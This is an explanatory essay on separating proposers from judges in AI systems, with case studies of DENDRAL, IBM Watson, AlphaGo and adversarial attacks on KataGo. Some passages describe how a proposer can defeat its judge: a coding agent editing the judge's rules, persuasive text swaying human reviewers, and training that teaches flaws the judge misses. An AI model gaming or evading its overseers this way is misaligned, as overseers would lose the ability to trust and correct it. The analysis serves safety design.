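# Separating Proposal from Judgment as a Safety Design Pattern

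## What it means to separate proposing from judging

Separating proposal from judgment means building an AI system in which one part produces possible answers, moves or actions and another part decides which to accept. IBM's question-answering system Watson worked this way. So do Go programs, commercial chatbots with filters, and coding agents with checks that approve or block their commands. Some researchers want to build far more capable systems this way because they expect the separation to make those systems easier to control.

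In travel booking, for example, one program might assemble itineraries from Lisbon to Oslo out of flights, connections and hotels. A second program checks each itinerary's price, the time between flights and whether the traveler arrives before a meeting. The first program is the proposer, the second is the judge, and each itinerary is a candidate. The judge may return a yes or no, or a number called the score. But the traveler cares about the candidate's true quality, which here means whether the trip goes well. An itinerary can score high and still include a 40-minute connection at an airport where changing planes always takes longer.

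A judge can be a few lines of arithmetic, a trained model or a person. The same language model can also be both proposer and judge, prompted twice with different instructions. This separates the roles, but using one model for both weakens the arrangement considerably.

### Three uses of a judge

Systems with the same two parts can behave very differently, depending on what happens to the judge's verdicts.

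In selection, the proposer produces many candidates, say fifty itineraries, and the system books the one the judge scores highest. The judge only has to rank them, so the system always books one, even if all fifty are poor.

A gate allows or blocks candidates one at a time. Its judge needs a threshold, and it may block every candidate, so the designers must also decide what the system does when that happens (the fallback).

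The verdicts can also be used to train the proposer to produce more of whatever scored well. Once training ends, the system may run without a judge. A judge's mistake in selection or at a gate results in one bad trip, but the same mistake in training can lead the proposer to keep suggesting bad trips.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is as old as AI research. In 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that gave the field its name, called a problem well defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. One way to solve such a problem is to try every answer in order, which the proposal dismissed as inefficient. Minsky's 1961 paper *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* estimated that a full search would involve some 10^40 move choices in checkers and 10^120 in chess. Early programs therefore paired the test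 with a generator that proposed only plausible answers, a design known as generate-and-test.

DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules, used this design in about 1970. Its data came from a mass spectrometer, which breaks up a sample's molecules and records the weights of the fragments. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg write in *On Generality and Problem Solving* that the Structure Generator listed chemically plausible molecules and contained no theory of mass spectrometry. A separate program, the Predictor, worked out what spectrum each molecule would give and compared it with the measured one. For the amino acid threonine, 1,758 structures were possible and 238 were chemically plausible. A crude rule about spectra, applied while the generator ran, cut these to two, and the Predictor ranked the right one first. The chemists could keep revising the Predictor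 as their theory improved.

But the team found that without that crude rule, the procedure broke down "because the generator is too prolific and the test is too expensive". To make the program usable, they moved some of the judge's knowledge into the proposer, which gave up part of the separation.

### The safety claim

There are two arguments for the design as a safety measure. First, people can inspect, replace or tighten the judge, or have it abstain (pass the case to someone else), without rebuilding the proposer. This is very useful when the proposer is a large neural network that is expensive to train and hard to understand, and the judge is smaller. Second, a bad proposal does no harm until the judge accepts it. Drexler's "open agency model" applies the idea to advanced AI by combining varied proposals with separate critics and with agents that carry out bounded tasks. He adds that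 the principle also suits ordinary systems.

A bad proposal is harmless only if the proposer can't affect the world without the judge's approval. A coding agent fails this condition if it can edit the file that holds the judge's rules. So does any proposer that gives persuasive text to a human judge, because the text affects the judge as they read it, before they approve or reject it.

A judge that selects or gates candidates is simple to replace. Replacing a judge fixes much less if its verdicts were used to train the proposer, because the proposer keeps what it learned from them. A stricter judge lets through fewer bad candidates (false negatives, in detection terms) but blocks more good ones (false positives). When a judge abstains, a person or another system must be ready to decide.

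The claim also leaves open whether the judge is reliable. The design relies on the judge, rather than the proposer, to be right, which helps only where judging is easier than proposing.

### When judging is easier than proposing

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Filling in a sudoku can take an hour, but checking that every row, column and box contains each digit once takes seconds. The P versus NP question generalizes this by asking whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Nobody had publicly settled the question by late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

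Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but other tasks vary. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives examples from across the range. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases spare a reviewer from reading the code. Somebody has to write the key or the tests first, so preparation saves work when many candidate solutions are checked against them.

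The number of right answers also affects how hard judging is compared with proposing. If a question has exactly one right answer, judging cannot be much harder than proposing, since anyone who can produce the answer can compare it with a candidate. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes this argument and shows that it no longer holds when many answers are right. A proposer then needs only one answer and can pick an easy one, while a judge must assess whatever it is given. For example, if the task is to name two graphs (networks of points and lines) that differ in structure, a proposer can give them different numbers of lines, but a judge may have to decide whether two graphs differ when they agree on every simple count.

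Whether a large program is secure depends on how it handles every input an attacker might try. One working attack is enough to prove it insecure and is quick to check, but a short list of harmless inputs can't prove it secure. The same judge can therefore be strong when the candidates are reports of flaws and weak when they are programs. The judge can reject anything it cannot follow and ask for a simpler version or a proof, but it will then reject some good candidates, and it will still fail against code that only looks simple.

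A plan meant to turn out well in ten years is hard to judge because its outcome is so far off. Minsky pointed out in 1961 that a test can't help someone decide whether to try something if it has to wait for a remote outcome. The judge of such a plan has to predict how it will turn out, so its score is a forecast of the plan's true quality and is subject to forecasting errors.

Even where judging is easier in principle, a particular model may be unable to do it. *Mind the Gap* (2024) had language models solve 288 four-by-four sudokus and then judge their own answers. Only the largest models benefited. The largest Qwen-2 model got about 9% right, and keeping only the answers it approved raised accuracy by 17 points, while smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. On trivia questions, the same large model was right 41% of the time and self-judging added less than a point, presumably because checking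 a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) qualifies the trivia result. In its controlled experiments with invented facts, models were better at judging facts than producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. The models of 2024 are weak by present standards, so the exact sizes and percentages are out of date, but the mismatch between a task's difficulty in principle and a given model's ability to judge it is still relevant.

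Results on harder material are mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models checked their own step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. This is encouraging, but a judge that approved every step would agree with the human markers exactly as often as the steps were right, so only the margin above that share reflects skill at judging.

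*Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it. The models flagged 70, so they could recognize most of the flaws they had written, which is an argument for a separate judging step. But they missed about one in five, even though they were looking for this kind of problem. The test also could not measure false alarms, because every piece was vulnerable and a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

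### What a judge needs

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) defines a usable judge by three properties. Its verdicts track the truth, it takes far fewer resources to run than the proposer, and it stays accurate when a process optimizes candidates against it, either by searching for high scores or by training toward them.

Judging proposals can take too much time or computation. This problem undid the general version of DENDRAL, and it has returned with coding agents. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what happens to agent-written code after projects merge it, argues that human labor no longer limits how fast code is written, but review is still limited by how fast people can understand it. The study measures some consequences of this mismatch, not the mismatch itself. It rightly warns that automating the review, the obvious fix, hands the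 decision to the same kind of system that wrote the code.

Ordinary testing misses the third property. Reddy and Karmakar built a small demonstration in which the task was to find a hidden four-step arithmetic program. One judge ran each candidate program and counted how many of eight outputs matched. The other was a simple statistical model trained to score programs from their surface features. With only one candidate to pick from, both judges' picks had an average quality of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 2,048 candidates, the picks of the judge that ran the programs averaged 0.83. The learned judge's picks improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse, ending at 0.10, while the scores it gave them kept rising.

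The experiment defined true quality as the result of running the program, so the first judge could not have failed, and the second was deliberately crude. In a larger version, the quality of the learned judge's picks leveled off instead of getting worse. Reddy and Karmakar still argue that every judge outside formal domains such as proof checking, program execution and games fails under enough pressure. Their tests with language models as judges support a weaker claim, since a stronger judge held up significantly better than a weak one.

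### A worked example

Suppose 20% of a proposer's candidates are good, and the judge is right 90% of the time about good and bad candidates alike. Out of 1,000 candidates:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Bad | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 accepted candidates 180 are good, which is 69%. People tend to expect something nearer 90%. The shortfall arises because bad candidates outnumber good ones four to one, so a small error rate on the bad ones still produces a lot of them. In symbols, with *g* for the share of good candidates and *p* for the judge's accuracy, the share of good ones among those accepted is

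*gp* / (*gp* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *p*)).

A judge that is right 99% of the time would raise the figure to 96%. If only 2% of candidates were good, 16% of those accepted by the 90% judge would be good. *Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression to analyze a robot that must open doors without being able to see whether they push or pull. The paper proves that using a judge to choose among several proposed actions beats taking the first one whenever the judge is right more than half the time.

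They state openly that this assumes independent errors, meaning the judge is no more likely to fail on the items where the proposer fails than on others. Two copies of one model are unlikely to meet that assumption. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models gain little from checking their own solutions, and that a judge helps less the more its own solutions resemble the proposer's. Models often favor answers that look like their own reasoning, even when those answers are wrong.

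Repeated attempts also make a bad candidate more likely to pass. If the judge wrongly accepts a bad candidate 10% of the time, and its errors are independent across checks, that candidate has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, even if the proposer learns nothing from the rejections.

A proposer that learns what the judge accepts does more damage. Suppose the 80 bad candidates the judge accepted all share a flaw it cannot detect, and it catches every other flaw. The proposer then learns which bad candidates pass, perhaps because it is trained on the judge's verdicts. It still produces 200 good candidates and 800 bad ones, but half of the bad ones now have the undetectable flaw. The judge accepts 180 good candidates and 400 bad ones, so the share of good ones drops from 69% to 31%. If all 800 have the flaw, the share is 18%, slightly below the 20% without a judge, because the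 judge still rejects 20 good candidates. The judge itself has not changed, so it would again be right 90% of the time if retested on the original 1,000 candidates.

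## How IBM's Watson scored hundreds of candidate answers

IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show, and in 2011 it beat two of the show's best players. Contestants hear a clue and race to press a buzzer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's total, and a wrong one subtracts it, but a player who stays silent loses nothing. A good player therefore needs both an answer and a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right.

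*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes a test of PIQUANT, IBM's earlier question-answering system, on 500 clues sampled at random from 15 years of *Jeopardy!*. After four weeks of adaptation, PIQUANT answered 13% of them correctly. Even on the 5% of clues where its confidence was highest, it got only 47% right. The team eventually replaced almost everything with a new architecture called DeepQA, which proposes candidate answers freely and does most of its analysis when judging them.

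### From a clue to several hundred candidates

One clue in the paper is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and the answer is Nixon. In the first step, question analysis, Watson parses the clue and looks for the word that gives the type of answer, such as "country" or "film". Here the only such word is "he". IBM found 2,500 different type words in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common covered less than half of them, so a short hand-made list of answer types would have missed many clues.

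Next, the primary search sends queries to several text search engines and databases. Candidate generation then extracts possible answers from the results, such as the title of an encyclopedia article or a name in a news story. A sentence about Ford pardoning Nixon can yield both men as candidates. This stage is meant only to avoid missing the right answer, and it produces several hundred candidates per clue. The team tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions.

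A soft filter then applies a few lightweight scorers, such as one that estimates whether a candidate is the right type of thing. Roughly 100 candidates pass. The others skip the more compute-intensive scoring and go straight to the final ranking. The filter saves work much as DENDRAL's crude rule did, but it is part of the judge and doesn't reduce the number of candidates the proposer generates.

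### What the scorers add

For each candidate that passes, Watson runs a second search for passages that contain both the candidate and the words of the clue. Having a separate judge helps here because putting a candidate into the clue turns an open question into a statement, which is easier to look up.

More than 50 scorers then assess the evidence. For example, the search might return the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". One scorer counts the words that the passage shares with the clue, and another measures the longest matching stretch of text. Both give Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. A third compares the grammatical and logical structure of the clue and the passage. It scores Nixon higher because the clue is about the person who received the pardon. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and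 Thoreau. A scorer that compares dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

Watson next merges candidates that mean the same thing, because the evidence for "John F. Kennedy" and "J.F.K." may come from different sources. But if it wrongly merges "J.F.K." with the airport of that name and then gives the airport as its answer, it discards a correct response. To reduce this risk, it normally keeps whichever form ranked higher before the merge.

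The last step turns all of a candidate's scores into one number between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ))

Each *x* is a score, and each *b* is a weight that determines how much that score counts. This formula is called logistic regression. *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (Gondek, Lally and colleagues, 2012) explains how IBM set the weights. IBM trained the formula on about 25,000 past questions with known answers. These supplied 5.7 million question-candidate pairs, each with 550 scores and other features. IBM also tried neural networks and several other methods, but logistic regression consistently did better.

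Some of those features compare a candidate with the others. For example, being a country is strong evidence for a candidate if no other candidate is a country, but weak evidence if most are.

In Watson's main ranking stages, wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 94 to one. A gate that checked each candidate separately with 90% accuracy would accept about ten wrong answers for every right one. Ranking can tolerate more scoring errors because the right answer only has to score higher than the others.

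An early version of Watson took two hours to do all this analysis for one question on a single processor, and IBM needed more than 2,500 processor cores to bring that down to between three and five seconds. Watson shows that a judge needing this much computation can work if its scorers can run in parallel and somebody will pay for the hardware, though a judge that needs less is preferable.

### Declining to answer

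Selection always produces a top candidate, even if it is a poor one, so Watson buzzed only if that candidate's confidence was above a threshold and otherwise stayed silent. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above one half, though Watson's decision also depended on the state of the game.

Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the value of a good confidence estimate with two imaginary systems that each get 40% of all questions right. The first has perfect confidence estimates, so if it answers only the half of the questions with the highest estimates, 80% of its answers are right. The second has uninformative estimates, so its accuracy stays at 40% however many questions it skips.

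When Watson answered 70% of more than 2,000 clues kept aside for testing, about 85% of its answers were correct. Out of every 100 clues, it got about 60 right, got 10 wrong and left 30 unanswered. At the end of 2008, about 70% of its answers were correct when it answered the same share of clues. Winning human players typically got to answer 40% to 50% of the clues and were correct on 85% to 95% of those, but they had to beat two opponents to the buzzer, and Watson had no opponents in its test.

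PIQUANT's 13% covers every clue, including those it would have done better to skip, so it is not comparable with the 85%. Comparing it with the 71% that a later version of Watson achieved when it had to answer everything is fairer and still shows a very large improvement, although that test left out puzzles and other special question types.

*Jeopardy!* players can usually choose not to answer, but a player who lands on a "Daily Double" must answer however unsure they are, and so must everyone in the final round. In both cases, players bet before they see the clue, so Watson had no candidate answers to score yet and had to base its bet on a prediction of its chance of answering correctly.

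### Reading and replacing parts of the judge

Because the scorers were separate, IBM could group their results into an "evidence profile" that people could read. For the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country", simple search scores favored Bolivia because its border dispute with Chile was often in the news. Watson correctly ranked Argentina first. The profile shows that Bolivia did well on popularity, but Argentina won because it had much stronger support on location, matching passages and source reliability. If Bolivia had won, a developer would have known from the profile which group of scorers to examine.

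Scorers were also easy to add or exchange. A new scorer had to report its results in a common format, and retraining then set its weight. Gondek and colleagues used this framework in more than 7,000 experiments. Their improvements to the merging and ranking stage alone raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over a simple version of the same formula. This is good evidence that developers can improve a judge without rebuilding the proposer.

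IBM also adapted DeepQA to questions from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, whose question-answering tests use simpler wording than *Jeopardy!*. In 2010 DeepQA got 51% of these right before adaptation and 67% after. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, an open-source system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, had both scored below 50% on TREC, though they had been designed for it. The team borrowed components from these two systems that identify the type of answer wanted and find candidates of that type in text. They also retrained the ranking formula on TREC questions, starting from what it had learned on *Jeopardy!*. Because the adaptation changed both the proposer and the judge, the 16-point gain does not show how much each change contributed. The parts were easy to exchange, since finding and fitting the borrowed components had taken just a few weeks in a first round in 2008.

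### When nobody proposes the right answer

A judge can only choose from the candidates it is given. The system's accuracy therefore cannot exceed its candidate recall, which is the share of questions for which the proposer includes the right answer among its candidates.

Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues measured that ceiling in *Finding needles in the haystack* (2012), using 3,344 unseen questions. The right answer was among the candidates for 87.17% of them, and Watson gave it for 71.32%, or about 2,385 questions. On about 530 others, the judge ranked a wrong answer above the right one. Even a perfect judge would have failed on the remaining 429 or so, because the right answer was not among the candidates.

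About three-quarters of those 429 failures happened in the search, usually because the clue contained a true but irrelevant detail. One clue asked which animal's neck provides lardo, a cured fat, and mentioned that the chef Mario Batali serves it. Batali's name dominated the search results. In the remaining quarter, the search found a suitable passage but the system did not extract the answer from it, often because the answer was an ordinary noun or verb rather than a name.

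Improving the proposer can matter as much as improving the judge. When the team restricted Watson to a single search method that retrieved ten passages, its accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 71.32% when it used all its search methods. One of the other methods ignores most of the clue and lists common examples of the type of answer needed. For a clue about the sense organs that a sea horse can move independently, the other searches missed "eyes", but it was third on the list of common sense organs.

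However, Chu-Carroll and colleagues warn that too many wrong candidates slow the system down and can make the right one harder to pick out. When the right answer is missing, some wrong answer still ranks first, and only the confidence threshold can stop Watson from giving it.

### Why the judge was under little pressure

Watson extracted its candidate answers from search results. The search engines looked for text that matched the clue and were not trained to find answers that the ranker would overrate. Watson differs in this way from later systems in which a learned reward model scores a language model's answers and may also be used to train the language model.

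The ranker still made mistakes, and these were correlated with the proposer's because both relied on much of the same text and the ranker used a document's position in the search results as one of its scores. For example, a clue about a country with an airport called Sunan produced strong textual evidence for Pyongyang, because most sources name the city and not the country. That evidence could outweigh the fact that Pyongyang isn't a country. IBM addressed this by letting North Korea, a candidate of the right type, share the evidence found for its capital. Errors like this one occurred only as often as ordinary text happened to cause them, because no part of the system searched for them.

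Most of the optimization pressure came from the engineers, who ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, according to Ferrucci and colleagues. A team that keeps whatever raises its results can end up fitting the quirks of its test, so IBM measured progress on questions the developers had not seen. The 85% precision is therefore credible for quiz clues and candidates found by search, but it doesn't show how the same ranker would perform against candidates written to get high scores.

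### Watson in medicine

IBM had thousands of old *Jeopardy!* questions with agreed answers, but much less data of this kind for medicine. *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012), a guide to moving the technology to new fields, calls sufficient data "absolutely key" to training and measuring the system. It also recommends that experts review the answer key after each test run, because Watson may give a correct answer that the key's author never considered.

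Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) faced this shortage with WatsonPaths, a system that broke a patient's case into smaller questions, put them to Watson and combined the answers. A question such as what causes hypertension has many right answers, and writing a complete answer key for such questions took too long. They instead used 1,039 questions from a medical quiz called Doctor's Dilemma, even though each of those has a single best answer. These worked better than the limited key they had written.

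On 500 unseen multiple-choice questions from medical test preparation, Watson got 42% right and WatsonPaths 48%. A simple search method got 30.6%, and guessing would have got about 20%. Because the questions came with answer options, the right answer was always among the candidates, unlike on *Jeopardy!*, so all of Watson's errors were failures of judgment. Lally and colleagues found that Watson did well when one phrase in a case pointed strongly to the correct diagnosis, and worse when another detail ruled out the diagnosis that the phrase suggested.

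Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals for recommending cancer treatments, is weaker evidence about DeepQA than its name suggests. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system built on knowledge selected by experts, with only limited machine learning. Reporters from the health news site STAT investigated it in 2017, and Scientific American carried their findings in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, trained the system on the treatments they preferred rather than on patient outcomes. In a session on bladder cancer that the reporters watched, the doctors had to give the system a recommendation for cases where six rounds of chemotherapy had failed, even though there was little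 evidence for any option.

Most published studies of the product measured how often it agreed with doctors. Across the 26 that Wu and colleagues reviewed, agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%, and it was generally lower for advanced cancers, for older patients and where hospitals could not easily obtain the recommended treatments. High agreement shows that the system matched local doctors' choices, but not that patients lived longer. Low agreement may only mean that a hospital in another country had different drugs.

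## Move proposals and position evaluation in Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player typically has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap.

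Watson ranked a fixed set of candidates, while AlphaGo runs its position evaluator many times before each move, and the results affect which candidates it examines next.

### The two networks

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), a policy network proposes moves and a value network judges positions. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. The team trained it on about 28 million positions from games between strong human players, and it predicted the human's move in 57% of unseen positions. The value network rates a position with one number between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).

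The value network was harder to train. When trained on human games, it memorized their results, and its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so a million positions from a few thousand games contain far less information than a million independent positions would. The team then had the program play itself and took one position from each of 30 million games. The errors on training and new games were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

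The team also trained a copy of the first policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, but AlphaGo played better with the original as its proposer. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the copy concentrates on a single best one. A proposer that works with a judge can include some bad candidates as long as it also includes good ones.

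### One round of the search

AlphaGo builds a tree in which each branch is a move and each node is the position that follows. It repeats four steps until its time runs out.

First it selects. Starting from the current position, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

and does the same at each later position until it reaches the edge of the tree. *Q*(*a*) is the average verdict so far on positions reached through the move. *P*(*a*) is the probability from the policy network. *N*(*a*) counts how often the search has tried the move, and *N* is the total for all moves from that position. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores, and AlphaGo used 5. The second term is a bonus for moves that the proposer likes and the search has rarely tried.

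Next, AlphaGo adds the new position to the tree, and the policy network assigns probabilities to the moves available there. The value network then estimates the position's value, and a fast, crude move-picker plays the game out to the end, which is called a rollout. AlphaGo averages the two results. Finally, it backs up the combined result by including it in the average for every move on the path to the position.

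Suppose the search has tried three moves 16 times in total, and take *c* = 1 to keep the numbers small:

| Move | *P* | Times tried | *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.13 | −0.07 |

The policy network rated A above B, but B's evaluations have been better so far, so the search selects B. Suppose it finds a strong reply for the opponent, and the new position scores −0.8. B's average drops from 0.30 to 0.08 and its total drops to 0.29. A's total is still 0.32, so the search selects A next.

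The proposer can still keep the judge from evaluating a good move. In this example, a move with a probability of 0.001 starts with a bonus of 0.004, which grows to only 0.04 if the move is still untried after 1,600 rounds. AlphaGo could in principle try any legal move, though it might run out of time first, whereas Watson could never choose an answer missing from its candidates.

When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, not the one with the highest average value, because a few outlying evaluations distort the count less than the average. The search also corrects some of the value network's errors. If the network overrates a position, the search returns to it and examines the replies, and the average falls. This only works if the network evaluates the later positions correctly.

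### Removing one part at a time

Silver and colleagues played versions of AlphaGo with parts removed against one another and other programs, allowing five seconds per move. They report strength in Elo points, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

| Version | Proposer | Judge | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaGo | Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| No value network | Policy network | Rollouts | 2,416 |
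| No rollouts | Policy network | Value network | 2,177 |
| No policy network | Simple move patterns | Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| No search | Policy network | None | 1,517 |

Removing the policy network weakened the program more than removing either the value network or the rollouts, but this doesn't prove that proposing moves matters more than judging positions. Without the value network, the program could still judge positions using rollouts, and vice versa. The version in the last row is the only one with neither, and it also has no search.

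The version with both judges won at least 95% of its games against each version with only one. The value network estimates how strong players would finish the game but may be wrong, while a rollout scores the final board exactly but reaches it through weak moves. Because their errors differ, averaging the two evaluations cancels some of the error. Here the benefit of independent errors comes from combining two judges, not from separating a judge from a proposer.

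### One network trained on its own search

AlphaGo Zero dropped human games and rollouts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network with two outputs, the move probabilities *p* and the value *v*. The network started with random weights and learned by playing itself, using 1,600 rounds of search for each move.

The search usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own, so the team trained the proposer to imitate the search. Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search tries them 400, 1,120 and 80 times. The training target is then 25%, 70% and 5%. For each position, training reduces

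(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and *π*(*a*) is the share of tries that the search gave to move *a*. The first term pulls the judge toward the actual result, and the second pulls the proposer toward the search. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days reached 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 when it played its top proposal without search. The version that beat Fan Hui scored 3,144 in the same comparison, using its full search. The proposer had learned to do much of what previously required a judge, but search still added more than 2,000 points.

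AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Silver (2017) describes the network as a replacement for the handwritten scoring function and move-ordering rules that earlier chess and shogi programs had used.

These programs propose and judge moves separately, but the two functions share almost all their weights. In a test on a fixed set of games, combining the two networks made move prediction slightly less accurate, reduced the value error and added about 600 Elo points. Sharing weights also makes the separation less useful for safety, because developers can't replace the judge without changing the proposer, and if the shared part of the network processes some pattern of stones incorrectly, both outputs can be wrong at once.

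### Why the loop did not drift

A loop like this could reinforce its own mistakes, because the judge guides the search, the search trains the proposer, and the proposer influences which positions the judge evaluates next. If the judge had learned only from the search's estimates, a mistaken evaluation could have kept reinforcing itself indefinitely.

The rules of Go prevent this because they determine who won each finished game, regardless of what the network predicted. If the judge overrates some kind of position, the side it favors keeps losing from there, and training corrects the error. Silver and colleagues report that learning went smoothly, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier research had suggested. Most tasks people give language models have no comparable final score, so training on a judge's verdicts is much riskier for those tasks.

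Resigned games were the one exception. To save computation, the program resigned games that it evaluated as lost, so the judge's own evaluation decided the result it was later trained on. The program therefore played 10% of games to the end with resignation turned off, and these games were used to set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations threw away a game the program could have won. Checking a sample in this way audits a judge with little extra work, wherever the true result can be obtained with more effort.

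Game results also controlled which network produced the training games. To replace the current best network, a new one had to win more than 55% of 400 games against it. This gate depended on wins, so a network could not pass it by assigning high values to its own positions.

However, the result shows only which copy won the game they played. If both copies overlook the same winning move, the result does not reflect that move, and the judge learns something false or nothing at all.

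### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program, trained by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They expected this because it was far stronger than any human, and because idealized versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

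The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see the weights. Because it would have learned little from losing every game to a much stronger opponent, it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

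The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-coded gate that blocked KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. With the gate in place, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo's playing strength barely changed.

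A new adversary, trained against the protected version using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, found a much more serious flaw. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring at many points but doesn't. For most of the game, its value output gives it a more than 99% chance of winning, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimate can stay high for many moves after its real chances of winning are gone.

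The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting well above human strength, although the adversary itself loses to amateurs. One member of the team, an expert player, learned its strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

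Testing KataGo on ordinary games would hardly reveal this flaw. If a dangerous ring came up once in 10,000 games, the flaw would lower KataGo's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. But an opponent that can steer almost every game toward a ring will almost certainly beat KataGo. The judge is accurate on ordinary positions, but that accuracy doesn't predict how well it will judge positions someone else chooses. KataGo didn't face such an opponent in self-play, because both sides had the same blind spot and neither had learned to attack it.

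### More search and later defenses

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the improvement was slow. When KataGo searched a million positions per move, the adversary still won 82% of 50 games. At ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it won 72%. Search improves on the judge's evaluation by looking at later positions, but the same network evaluates those too. If it detects the danger only just before the capture, the search has to reach almost that point, through moves that the proposer may rarely suggest.

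KataGo's developers tried to fix the flaw through training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions in which the ring trick was under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only light search. After more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary was winning again with a slightly different ring.

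*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests this defense on newer networks and adds two more. The first alternates for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The second replaces KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each row below gives the result for an adversary trained against that row's program.

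| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so small gaps between rows mean little. All five won by capturing rings. Human players find the variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them almost one by one.

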